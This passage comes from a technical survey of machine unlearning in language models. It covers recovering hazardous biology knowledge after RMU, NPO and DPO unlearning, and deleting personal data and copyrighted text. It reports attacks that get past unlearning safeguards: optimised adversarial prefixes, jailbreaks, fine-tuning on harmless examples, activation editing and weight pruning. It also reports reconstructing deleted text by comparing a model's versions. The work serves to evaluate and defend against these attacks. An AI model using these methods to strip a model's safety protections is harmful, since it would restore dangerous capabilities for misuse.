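*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can tell it that a tiger is a big striped cat, and it can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would damage what the model knows about other things, such as zebras. The argument relies on examples rather than measurements, but it applies even to a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training, which is the best result any unlearning method could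 achieve. The paper concludes that a developer who wants to control content also needs filters.

Stronger attackers can insert more information through the prompt. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested soft prompts on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. A Llama 2 model that had never trained on these fictitious authors needed about 3.1 soft tokens on average to produce the target answers. Versions that had learned and then unlearned them needed 3.1 to 3.4, which was not a statistically significant difference. A single soft token could make a model output 150 random characters. In these cases the attacker supplied the answer.

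An attack does not show that unlearning failed if it extracts the same text from a model that was never trained on that text. Evaluators should therefore also run every recovery attack on such a model, where one exists, and count only the difference between the two results.

The objection matters more for some threats than for others. Someone who wants a stranger's medical record gains nothing by typing it into the prompt, and Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument. With hazardous knowledge, a trained biologist might supply the missing concepts and use the model for the remaining reasoning, whereas a novice would not know what to supply. For that threat, true forgetting is better understood as forcing attackers to bring the knowledge or teach it to the model themselves, which some will find easy.

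### One selection worked through

Suppose a publisher asks a company to stop its writing assistant from reciting a series of novels. The company looks up copyrighted text in the table, finds that the minimum depth is behavioural suppression, and applies gradient ascent. This choice is reasonable while the assistant is only a hosted chatbot, but the company's later decisions change the depth required.

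| The company's decision | Answer from the survey's scheme | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offer chat only | Suppression | Suppression, tested with paraphrases and partial quotations |
| Announce the unlearning publicly | Attenuation, because users who read the announcement become grey-box adversaries | Suppression, tested by people who know the method |
| Let customers fine-tune | Suppression, if customers do not know about the unlearning | Suppression that the company reapplies and tests after each job |
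| Publish the weights | Suppression by threat, true forgetting by adversary class | Something close to true forgetting, or no release of this version |

The announcement changes what users know but not what they can do. It is a reason to test with better prompts. The company could also compare each output with the text of the novels before sending it to the user.

The fine-tuning service is the bigger change, and the survey's definition of grey-box access does not cover it. Hu and colleagues trained an unlearned model on general facts about the Harry Potter characters, which any customer could write, and the model then produced memorised text from the books. The company might reapply its unlearning after each fine-tuning job, but it would have to test whether this works for verbatim text, and screening outputs would still be worthwhile.

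If the company publishes the weights, it loses both options. It could instead train a new model without the novels or try Lee and colleagues' imitation method, though their experiments removed broad skills such as Korean and multiplication rather than particular books.

This company has little reason to worry that users can give a model information it lacks. A reader who pastes in one chapter already has it, and a model that was never trained on the next chapter cannot recite it. If the publisher had been worried about dangerous biology instead, the company would have needed a filter even after perfect unlearning.

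## Unlearned hazardous knowledge under increasing attacker access

Researchers have tried many attacks on models that had unlearned dangerous biology, from asking plain questions to editing the model while it runs. Many used the same benchmark, WMDP, and the same unlearning method, RMU, so their results show fairly directly how much protection each further kind of access removes.

### What WMDP measures

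*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers started from threat models that list the stages of developing and using a weapon, and asked about knowledge that would help at each stage.

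A public test of this kind could itself help an attacker, so this one leaves out the most sensitive material and covers knowledge that leads up to it, resembles it or forms part of it. To check whether this was a fair substitute, researchers also tested two models on 122 biology questions that had been judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

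According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon. They don't think a high score necessarily makes a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Later attacks showed that a low score is weak evidence of missing knowledge if the developer has applied unlearning.

Li and colleagues propose unlearning for companies that keep their weights private. The main attacker they consider sees the model's text and word probabilities but not its activations. If a customer fine-tunes the model, the company can apply unlearning to the new version before deploying it. They also suggest that a company could keep the full model for approved users, such as virologists, and give everyone else the unlearned one.

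### How RMU works

RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, scrambles a model's activations when it reads dangerous material, as the previous section described. The developer picks a random direction u and trains a few of the early layers to minimise

mean over forget set of ‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain set of ‖M_θ(t) − M_0(t)‖²

Here M_θ(t) is the model's activation at token t during this training, and M_0(t) is the original model's activation at the same token. The constant c sets the size of the disturbance, and α sets the weight given to the retained text.

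Łucki and colleagues examined a public copy of Zephyr-7B in which RMU had targeted three of the 32 layers. They found that words such as "virulence" disrupt the model whatever the user intends. In one question, the disruption began at the first token of that word and affected every token after it. When a user asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, the model recommended washing hands and then produced nonsense.

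### Ordinary questions and adversarial prompts

Łucki and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, a common training method that they used to teach the model to refuse. They always took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, so a model could not lower its score by declining to reply. On ordinary questions from WMDP-Bio, RMU scored 29.9%, NPO 29.5% and DPO 27.9%, although the DPO model also lost the most general ability. Unlearning therefore hid the answers no better than refusal training did from an attacker who only asks plain questions.

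Łucki and colleagues found that simple jailbreaks achieved little against RMU, whether they paraphrased questions, translated them into less common languages or added malicious examples to the prompt. A more skilled attacker with only chat access might still succeed. Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that hand-crafted attacks have jailbroken RMU even though it resists many automated ones.

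The automated attack GCG also seemed to fail at first. Li and colleagues tested it on only two questions, using Yi-34B after applying CUT, a close relative of RMU that they describe in the same paper. GCG extracted the answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing.

The adapted search that raised RMU's score to 53.9% also used few questions. Łucki and colleagues optimised its prefixes on six, but the prefixes worked across the whole benchmark. They raised NPO's score to 46.0% and DPO's to 49.0%. One prefix gave 51.4% when the question was in the model's chat format but 31.2% when it was plain text, so an evaluator who tries only one format could miss a working attack.

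A separate attack designed for RMU used the model's activations to choose small changes to each question's wording. On the altered questions, the unlearned model scored within 2.2 points of the original model. The same questions also raised the score of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model with its own version of RMU, by up to 29%. An attacker with no access to a hosted model's internals might therefore be able to develop prompts on a public model and reuse them on the hosted one.

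### Fine-tuning on harmless text

A customer who can fine-tune a model doesn't need a clever prompt to recover unlearned knowledge. Łucki and colleagues trained on their ten harmless examples three times, making thirty small updates. This restored less of the score for DPO and NPO than for RMU.

| Method | Before | After ten harmless examples | Share of the lost accuracy that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
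| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

The paper's introduction claims that ten unrelated examples can "completely undo" unlearning. This slightly overstates these numbers, since recovering the full score for all three methods took 1,000 examples. The abstract more accurately says "most".

The "unrelated" examples were about general biology, which is close to WMDP's subject, though they had nothing to do with its answers. For NPO and DPO, Łucki and colleagues turned the texts into multiple-choice questions, so part of the gain may come from the model relearning to answer such questions after it had learned to avoid them.

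### Fine-tuning on other dangerous facts

An attacker may also have some of the forgotten material and train the model on it. If the model then answers correctly, it might have learned the answer from the attacker, which makes the results harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that nobody could work out from one another. For example, knowing the dates of other events does not help anyone work out whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

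They define complete removal by imagining that the fact had been different. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of a model trained in a world where Y is true, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, someone who studied the unlearned weights would be no better at guessing the answer than someone who had never seen them.

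Nobody can directly calculate how much unlearned information remains in a language model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn 785 facts, fine-tune the model on 628 of them, and test it on the other 157. If the fine-tuning also restores the 157 facts it did not include, those facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, to which they applied RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts came from WMDP (with overlapping questions removed), the general test MMLU, and a list of twentieth-century events. They considered only unlearned versions whose accuracy on other material had fallen by no more than 5%. For every method, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model had after the same training.

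The 88% is the attacked model's score divided by the original model's, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the forgotten facts came back. Suppose the original model scores 65% and the attacked one 57.2%, a ratio of 88%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, a ratio of 38%. If we subtract those 25 points from both scores to correct for guessing, the attacked model has about 80% of the original's knowledge. Deeb and Roger also chose the training settings that gave the best result on the test facts, which an attacker without the answers could not do. Neither point changes the conclusion that most of the information was still there.

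They also tested unlearning on invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning shortly beforehand. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on such recent additions than on knowledge from the original training. A benchmark that uses newly taught fictitious facts may therefore lead a deployer to overestimate how robust unlearning would be for real biological knowledge.

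For RMU, training on related data helped the attacker only slightly more than training on harmless data. Łucki and colleagues recovered 62.4% with five examples from the forget set and 61.6% with ten harmless ones. A host that screens customers' training data for dangerous biology would not flag the harmless examples.

### Reading and editing the model's internals

Someone with the weights can inspect a model's activations without changing the model. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the right answer from the activations of a model treated with CUT. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that CUT had done more than superficially hide the information. Łucki and colleagues used a similar technique that converts each layer's activations into an answer letter. It scored at most 31.8% on the RMU model and 38.6%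 on the NPO model.

Editing the activations, by contrast, fully restored the RMU model's score, to 64.7% against the original's 64.4%. The 0.3-point difference is only about four of the 1,273 questions, and in the chat format the attacked model scored slightly below the original (63.0% against 63.5%), so there is no good evidence that the attacked model contained more knowledge than the original.

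The attack compared the unlearned model with the original to find what RMU had changed. Without the original, Łucki and colleagues recovered 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on which harmless text they used for comparison, and general ability fell by a few points. A developer who publishes only the unlearned version therefore makes this attack harder. But Łucki and colleagues note that an attacker could get a substitute for the original by first fine-tuning the protection away.

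They also removed the 0.9% of weights that seemed most responsible for RMU's effect, which raised its score to 54.0%. The same approach raised NPO's score to 40.4%.

These experiments tested only a few methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that developers should use attacks on a model's internals to assess important models before deployment. They add that even defences designed to resist tampering can be easy to undo, and they published 64 models that let other researchers study why some removals last longer than others. According to Łucki and colleagues, the same group had already found in a 2024 workshop paper that eight methods of removing capabilities, including RMU, were vulnerable to varying degrees.

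### Twelve methods in three families

Since the 2024 experiments by Łucki and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger, researchers have developed hardened versions of both NPO and RMU. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests several of these in a comparison of twelve methods on Llama-3 8B Instruct.

Fan and colleagues sort unlearning methods into three families. Divergence-driven methods, such as NPO and gradient difference, push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. Representation misalignment methods, such as RMU, disrupt the model's internal activations. Rejection-based methods, among which they include DPO, train the model to refuse or say it doesn't know.

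They fine-tuned the models in two ways. Relearning used 100 steps of training on the forget set itself. Unrelated fine-tuning used 250 larger steps on mathematics problems, the sentiment of film reviews or logical relations between sentences. They also tried the adapted prompt search from Łucki and colleagues, and compressed the models to four bits per weight, a common way to save memory.

| Test | Divergence-driven | Representation misalignment | Rejection-based |
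|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning from the forget set | Most resistant | Less resistant | Less resistant |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Less resistant (NPO compared with RMU) | More resistant | DPO holds up best |
| Adversarial prompts | More resistant | Generally vulnerable | From almost no resistance (ELM) to almost no loss (IDK+AP) |
| Compression to four bits | Little change | General ability falls more than the hazardous score | General ability falls more than the hazardous score |

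The table describes the methods without special hardening. Relearning was the most damaging kind of fine-tuning overall. A method's resistance to adversarial prompts correlated more closely with its resistance to relearning than with its resistance to unrelated training. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial prompting and relearning are both worst-case searches that use forgotten material.

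The result for unrelated fine-tuning seems to contradict Łucki and colleagues, who found that NPO resisted fine-tuning on harmless examples much better than RMU. The two groups used different models and settings, but the training data may also explain the difference, since Łucki and colleagues used biology data and Fan and colleagues used unrelated tasks. A host whose customers mostly train models to sort film reviews may therefore need a different unlearning method from one that serves biology companies.

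Hardening usually helped. Two hardened versions of NPO resisted the attacks better than plain NPO did. The first seeks weights for which small changes have little effect on what the model has forgotten, and the second trains the forgetting to survive further fine-tuning. But the second version's unlearning had used the same set of mathematics problems that Fan and colleagues later used as one of their three unrelated tasks, so that part of its test was easier than it looks. Hardened versions of RMU had mixed results. TAR, which trains against tampering, was more robust but lost some ability to write useful answers, and latent adversarial training brought no consistent improvement.

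### Answers that the model has to write

A multiple-choice test can count unlearning as successful even when the model can't write a sensible reply. In an example about virus genomes from Fan and colleagues, models treated with the unlearning methods NPO and RMU both picked the same wrong letter. When they had to write the answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced "it is not the way it is added by someone".

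The reason is clearest for NPO. Fan and colleagues found that it makes all four answer letters very unlikely, with nearly equal probabilities, while the most probable next words are nonsense. An evaluator who picks the likeliest letter is therefore choosing among answers the model would not have given. RMU keeps the letters plausible but changes their ranking.

This also affects estimates of how much unlearning damages a model's general abilities. When Fan and colleagues averaged scores on several multiple-choice tests, NPO and RMU had kept similar amounts of general ability, but NPO did much worse than RMU at following written instructions and solving mathematics problems. They acknowledge that this damage may partly explain NPO's resistance to adversarial prompts, because a model that struggles to write anything is also less likely to write something dangerous.

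On multiple-choice questions, rejection-based methods hid hazardous knowledge less well than the other families, which is one reason few researchers use them for unlearning. But DPO looked better when models had to write their answers. It did the best of the rejection-based methods, and models trained with it followed instructions and solved mathematics problems about as well as the original model. Fan and colleagues rank representation misalignment highest for forgetting and general ability combined, followed by rejection and then divergence. On forgetting alone, the divergence-driven methods do best.

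Their test of written answers is still fairly close to multiple choice. The prompt lists the four options, which someone planning an attack would not have, and gives two examples of the expected format. Another model then judges whether the reply agrees with the correct option.

### Newer methods and old tests

Work in 2026 has continued to improve on RMU's original results. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) presents UUE, which scored lower than RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity and slightly higher on MMLU, on both Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B. The comparison measures forgetting by accuracy on ordinary questions, so it is evidence about people who ask such questions and does not establish how well UUE would resist fine-tuning or edited activations.

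Researchers have tested two 2026 methods more severely, BLADE and one by McKinney and colleagues, and both were still vulnerable to fine-tuning. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* warned in 2024 that features shared by many benchmarks can make apparent progress misleading. A lower WMDP score can mislead in this way, since RMU already brought scores close to random guessing while most of the knowledge it hid was still recoverable.

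### How the ranking changes with the attacker

Each column of Łucki and colleagues' WMDP-Bio results shows a single protected model under different attacks, which allows a direct comparison. Lower scores mean better protection, and the best score in each row is in bold.

| What the attacker does | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | **27.9%** |
| Reads activations | **31.8%** | 38.6% | 48.2% |
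| Uses an optimised prefix | 53.9% | **46.0%** | 49.0% |
| Fine-tunes on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | **52.7%** | 57.0% |
| Fine-tunes on five forgotten examples | 62.4% | **47.4%** | 57.3% |
| Removes selected weights | 54.0% | **40.4%** | 50.4% |
| Edits activations, using the original model | 64.7% | **45.1%** | 50.7% |

The ranking changes with the attacker's access. The three methods perform almost equally on ordinary questions, though RMU preserves more general ability. RMU is also the best at hiding knowledge from an attacker who only reads the model's activations, but it is the worst against every attack in the lower five rows. A developer who chose a method from the first two rows and then published the weights would have chosen poorly.

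The ranking of RMU and NPO also depends on the subject. In cybersecurity, the optimised prefix gave scores of 35.3% against RMU and 37.0% against NPO, the reverse of the order in biology. The original model scored only 42.6% in cybersecurity, which leaves less room for differences, and Łucki and colleagues warn that these results are more volatile.

Compressing a model can reverse the ranking of unlearning methods even when no attacker is involved. Fan and colleagues tested how much of a set of books a model could still recall after unlearning, where a lower score is better. NPO initially did far better than RMU, scoring 2.1 against 24.4. After compression to four bits, NPO's score rose to 30.3 and RMU's fell to 8.2. RMU's apparent improvement came with a collapse in recall of the material it was meant to keep, so it had mostly just become a worse model. Compression did not reverse the ranking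 on WMDP.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025), which covers nine methods, 16 measures and three benchmarks, likewise found SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and RMU strong overall but the rankings quite sensitive. A deployer therefore needs to choose a defence using a comparison that includes the attacks the named adversary could carry out, on the subject in question and on the model in the form people will run, rather than taking the winner of a general comparison.

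NPO usually came out best under attack, but after ten harmless examples, the model unlearned with it still answered more than half of the questions correctly. These results help the developer of a chat service choose between methods and decide where to add filters, but for published weights they are mainly a reason not to rely on any of the three methods.

### What a recovered score means for real harm

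If an attack adds no relevant information, a higher score shows that the model had kept the knowledge, but not that it could help anyone make a weapon. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options. A score of s percent then means it knows (s − 25)/75 of the answers. By this rough measure, Zephyr knew about 53% before unlearning, 7% after RMU and 39% after the optimised prefix. Complete recovery would therefore return a small model to knowing about half the answers on a test that excludes the most dangerous material.

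The recovered model may also be hard to use. Łucki and colleagues found that the highest-scoring prefixes did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. Other prefixes easily produced fluent answers, but these were often wrong and overconfident. A novice could waste months on errors that an expert might notice. A test that counts any fluent and willing reply as a successful jailbreak would overstate what the novice gained.

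Some of the knowledge that WMDP tests would give an attacker little help, even if the model explained it perfectly. Li and colleagues write that their questions about building a biological agent mostly cover things that a person with little skill could readily find online. WMDP doesn't compare the model with online sources, so it doesn't measure uplift. It also doesn't test whether a model can plan a project or work out why an experiment failed, which could matter more than recalling facts.

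The limits of multiple-choice tests apply to low scores as well as high ones. A developer who dismisses a score of 60% after an attack because the questions are unrealistic cannot cite a score of 30% as proof that a model is harmless. A more informative test would be to attack the model with the named adversary's access and budget, then give the recovered model to people with that adversary's skills. Comparing their work with that of similar people who had only a search engine would show how much the recovered knowledge helped.

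## Deleting personal data and copyrighted text

Someone seeking hazardous knowledge can use any source that supplies it, but someone seeking private or copyrighted material usually wants a particular record or passage. Developers who delete this material face four adversaries, who need different kinds of access.

| Adversary | What they want | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| A user who draws out text | A passage from a book, or a fact about a person | Queries, and usually the opening of the passage or a question to ask |
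| An auditor or attacker who tests for a record | To learn whether the record was in the training data | The record, and the probabilities the model gives to its words; the strongest tests also require training many similar models |
| Someone who compares versions | The deleted text | The weights, or at least the word probabilities, from before and after the deletion |
| Someone who misuses deletion requests | A worse model, or other people's data | The ability to request deletions; some attacks also require planted records or knowledge of the model |

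### Drawing out passages and facts

An output filter that checks replies for protected text works well for long passages, because a reply rarely contains fifty words of a novel by accident. It is less suitable for short facts, because blocking every reply that contains the word "Spain" to protect one person's nationality would also block many unrelated replies. The host also has to keep the protected text or a fingerprint of it, which is a problem when someone has asked the host to erase that text.

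Model editing aims to remove the fact itself. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and similar methods to delete single facts, then counted an attack as successful if the deleted answer was among the attack's 20 candidates. With access to the hidden states of GPT-J, an open model, they recovered 38% of the deleted answers, because the middle layers still contained information about answers that the final output no longer gave. Rephrasing the question, which requires only the ability to query the model, recovered 29%.

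They chose a budget of 20 guesses because some attackers can check each guess, as with a password, or act on all of them, as when harassing someone at several possible email addresses. A person who gets 20 possible diagnoses for a neighbour and cannot check them learns much less.

Patil and colleagues then also deleted the facts from the middle layers, which cut the attack success rate from 38% to 2.4% without further damage to the model's other knowledge. That defence did worse against attacks it was not designed for. Editing with rephrased questions stopped the rephrasing attack only when the edits were aggressive enough to damage the model. No defence worked against every attack.

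### How to score a membership inference test

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe membership inference as a game. A referee tosses a coin and picks a record either from the training data or from similar data that the model never saw. The attacker gives the record a score and calls it a member if the score is above a chosen threshold. Two rates describe the result:

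true-positive rate = members correctly identified / all members

false-positive rate = non-members wrongly identified / all non-members

Many papers instead report accuracy, or the AUC, which is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show why average accuracy misleads. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, but only the first reliably exposes anybody.

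A membership-inference attack on an image classifier was 60% accurate overall, but of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training images, only 48% were. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training images. Its accuracy came from recognising images that the model had not trained on. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

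Even this score can mislead if members are rare, as *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out. Suppose a test identifies 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. About 91% of its positive results are correct if half the candidate records are members, but only about 1% are correct if one in a thousand is. An auditor checking a record that the company probably used can therefore trust a positive result far more than an attacker testing a list of strangers can.

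Tests for whether a language model was trained on a particular record have had limited success. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. Their attack compared a target model's error on a record with the errors of 128 similar models, some of which had trained on that record. The AUC never reached 0.7 against models that had seen their data once. Some earlier papers reported about 0.8, but the texts outside their training data were newer than those in it, so the tests may have partly detected the texts' dates.

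Training on the same records repeatedly makes them easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A hospital that fine-tunes a model several times on the same patient records should probably worry more than the modest results for single-pass training suggest. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect a text and how easily they could extract it, so developers have to test for both risks.

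### Rare records

Developers usually test unlearning by deleting a random sample of records. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that this obscures the risk to the people most exposed, because models tend to memorise unusual records more strongly. By "minority" they mean any group of records that share a rare value, whether or not it is demographic.

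One of their datasets was the Enron emails, where Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times and Allentown's, 484, appears once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on a sample and deleted 1% of it in three ways. They removed random emails, the same emails with the area code changed to the rarest one, and emails that really contained rare codes. The altered emails isolate the effect of rarity, since nothing else in them changed. The measure was

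leakage = (AUC for unlearned model − AUC for retrained model) / AUC for retrained model

Zero means that the test does no better than on a model that never saw the emails. These are the results for a simple test based on the model's error:

| Unlearning method | Random emails | Same emails, rare code | Emails with real rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
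| Retraining only the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Langevin unlearning, which adds noise in training and unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

Retraining the last layers left more than four times as much leakage for the rare emails as for the random ones, so a developer who tested only random emails would think it had almost worked. Across six unlearning methods, three tests, three datasets and two models, Wei and colleagues found at least 20% more leakage for rare records in most cases. The first row shows that much of the gap existed before unlearning, so a developer could also reduce it by training differently.

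Some results for Llama 2 went the other way. With gradient ascent, random emails were further from the target than rare ones, with leakage of −0.562 and −0.464 respectively. A negative value means the model treats the deleted emails as less familiar than a retrained model would, which can itself reveal the deletion.

Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst of the three results. This is clearly better than testing random records, but each figure is still an average over a group, so one person in the group could fare much worse. They also trained on the data five times. Given what Hayes and colleagues found about repetition, the figures are better evidence about fine-tuned models than about models trained on a web page only once.

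### Comparing the model before and after deletion

Retraining without a record is the standard that other unlearning methods try to match, but it doesn't protect the record from someone who has kept the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on news articles, then repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the data removed. Their attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and wanted the rest.

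| Models the attacker used | Passages completed exactly |
|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% |
| Old model only | 10.1% |
| Both | 22.4% |

The deletion increased the risk to anyone whose text was in the old model, because the difference between the two models' predictions helps reveal what the developer removed. The effect was smaller for Llama 2, where the attack's success rate rose from 38.4% with the old model to 43.8% with both. On invented patient records, the success rate rose from 14% to 21%. A developer who tested only the new model would have missed this increase in risk.

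Approximate unlearning can leak much more. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attacker who has the weights from before and after unlearning and knows nothing about the deleted text. In many models, unlearning changes the stored entries only for words that occur in that text, so the attacker gets a list of words to reassemble. After a developer used NPO to remove eight news sentences at a time from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the attack reproduced 95% of them exactly. With 128 sentences at a time, it reproduced 73–74%, depending on the dataset.

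In a smaller model, the attack recovered 51% of the sentences after NPO and 5% after full retraining. An attacker with only word probabilities from both versions recovered 28% after NPO. All these models had trained on the text at least four times, and recovery rose with each further pass. Text used only once in training is therefore probably harder to reconstruct.

A similar attack reconstructs images. In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025), using both versions cut the error in reconstructed chest X-rays from 0.208 to 0.064.

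Technical defences have been disappointing. Compressing the unlearned model to four bits per weight left the 95% unchanged. In *TRACE*, adding noise during unlearning reduced the attacker's success but also weakened the unlearning. Wu and colleagues added noise during retraining, but the amount needed to remove most of the attacker's advantage also destroyed most of what the model had learned from the retained articles.

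Keeping the old version away from attackers is easier. A host can restrict access to old copies and stop returning word probabilities, though it cannot stop customers from using probabilities they have already saved. Staff and auditors may still need both versions for legitimate reasons. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot restrict access to the old version, because anyone may have kept a copy.

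### Deletion requests as an attack

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) considers people who request deletions to make a model worse. It classifies these attackers by how many records they can get deleted, how many of those they can choose, and what they know. An attacker might have no access to the model, see its outputs, or know its weights before and after each deletion. Some know part of the training data, and others have planted records in it.

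In experiments on image classifiers, deleting a random 30% of the data and retraining hardly changed accuracy. Deleting a carefully chosen 30% could presumably do more harm. Jasiorski and colleagues also cite attacks in which the attacker requests the deletion of records the model never trained on. A host can prevent these attacks by checking each request against hashes of its training data.

The paper's defence, "healing", trains the model on a spare record similar to each one deleted. The paper acknowledges the paradox that this puts back some of what the deletion removed. That may be harmless for photographs of cats, but a publisher that wanted its novel deleted would be unlikely to accept training on a near-copy.

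Deletion requests can also expose the data of people who made no request. Suppose a service publishes the median of five salaries. Three are 30, 40 and 50, and the other two are very high ones contributed by an attacker. The median is 50. If the attacker withdraws both records, the median becomes 40, so the attacker has learned two other people's salaries.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset through deletion requests, even if the operator retrains perfectly each time. The number of records must grow with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The proof uses specially constructed tasks and does not demonstrate the attack on a chatbot. It does show that perfect retraining is the wrong target if the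 deployer must also protect the people whose data remains.

### Differential privacy and partitioned retraining

A developer who needs a guarantee can train with differential privacy, which caps the true-positive rate of any membership test at e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 0.27% of members. But the guarantee covers one record, and a person may appear in many. If ten emails contain the same phone number, ε for that person is effectively 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. The bound is then far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Protecting people therefore requires treating all of a person's records as a unit, which takes more noise. A novel that hundreds of websites quote raises the same problem.

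Differential privacy also helps against someone who compares the models from before and after a deletion. If the original model was trained with differential privacy and the developer later retrains without the record, the new model contains nothing about that record, so the original privacy bound still limits what the two models together can reveal about its contents. Adding noise only at the time of deletion cannot achieve this, because the old model has already memorised the text.

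Differential privacy has to be in place before training, but noisy unlearning methods try to provide a guarantee afterwards. *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines that guarantee as requiring unlearning to produce any set of models neither much more nor much less often than retraining would. Langevin unlearning gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness in Wei and colleagues' tests, but its formal bound is too loose to use in practice.

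Partitioned retraining, or SISA, reduces the computation needed for exact deletion. The developer splits the data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. To delete one record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which takes about 1/k of the computation of full retraining. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. With ten parts, ten random requests affect about 6.5 parts on average, and a malicious customer with records in every part could force the developer to retrain every model.

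In Jasiorski and colleagues' tests with three parts, accuracy on one set of images started at 94.6%, compared with 95.3% for a single model. It fell steadily as they deleted more data. A language model split this way would also need more computation to run, because every part has to process each query. Since the result is still exact retraining without noise, it offers no guarantee against someone who kept the old version.

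| Adversary | Reasonable defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| User who wants verbatim text from a hosted model | Output filter | Checking every reply; keeping the text or a fingerprint |
| Attacker with a simple membership test | Approximate unlearning, tested on rare records | Some loss of general ability; computation was at most about 2% of the original fine-tuning in Wei and colleagues' tests |
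| Attacker with a strong membership test | Differentially private training, or partitioned retraining if the attacker has only the new model | Accuracy, or storage and several models to run |
| Someone who compares versions | Differentially private original training; strict control of old copies | Accuracy; harder auditing and rollback |
| Someone who misuses deletion requests | Checking that requests are genuine, and handling them in batches | Staff time and slower deletion |

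### What erasure and copyright law ask for

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, for instance if they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. The article does not mention trained models, retraining or attackers, so researchers have supplied the technical standard. Wei and colleagues, for example, assume a developer complies if nobody can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one.

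The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, came closer to naming an adversary in its *Opinion 28/2024*. The opinion covers when a model counts as anonymous, not how to delete a record. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. This test considers an attacker's costs and time but doesn't specify how much of either to assume, so a company still has to argue for its own figures.

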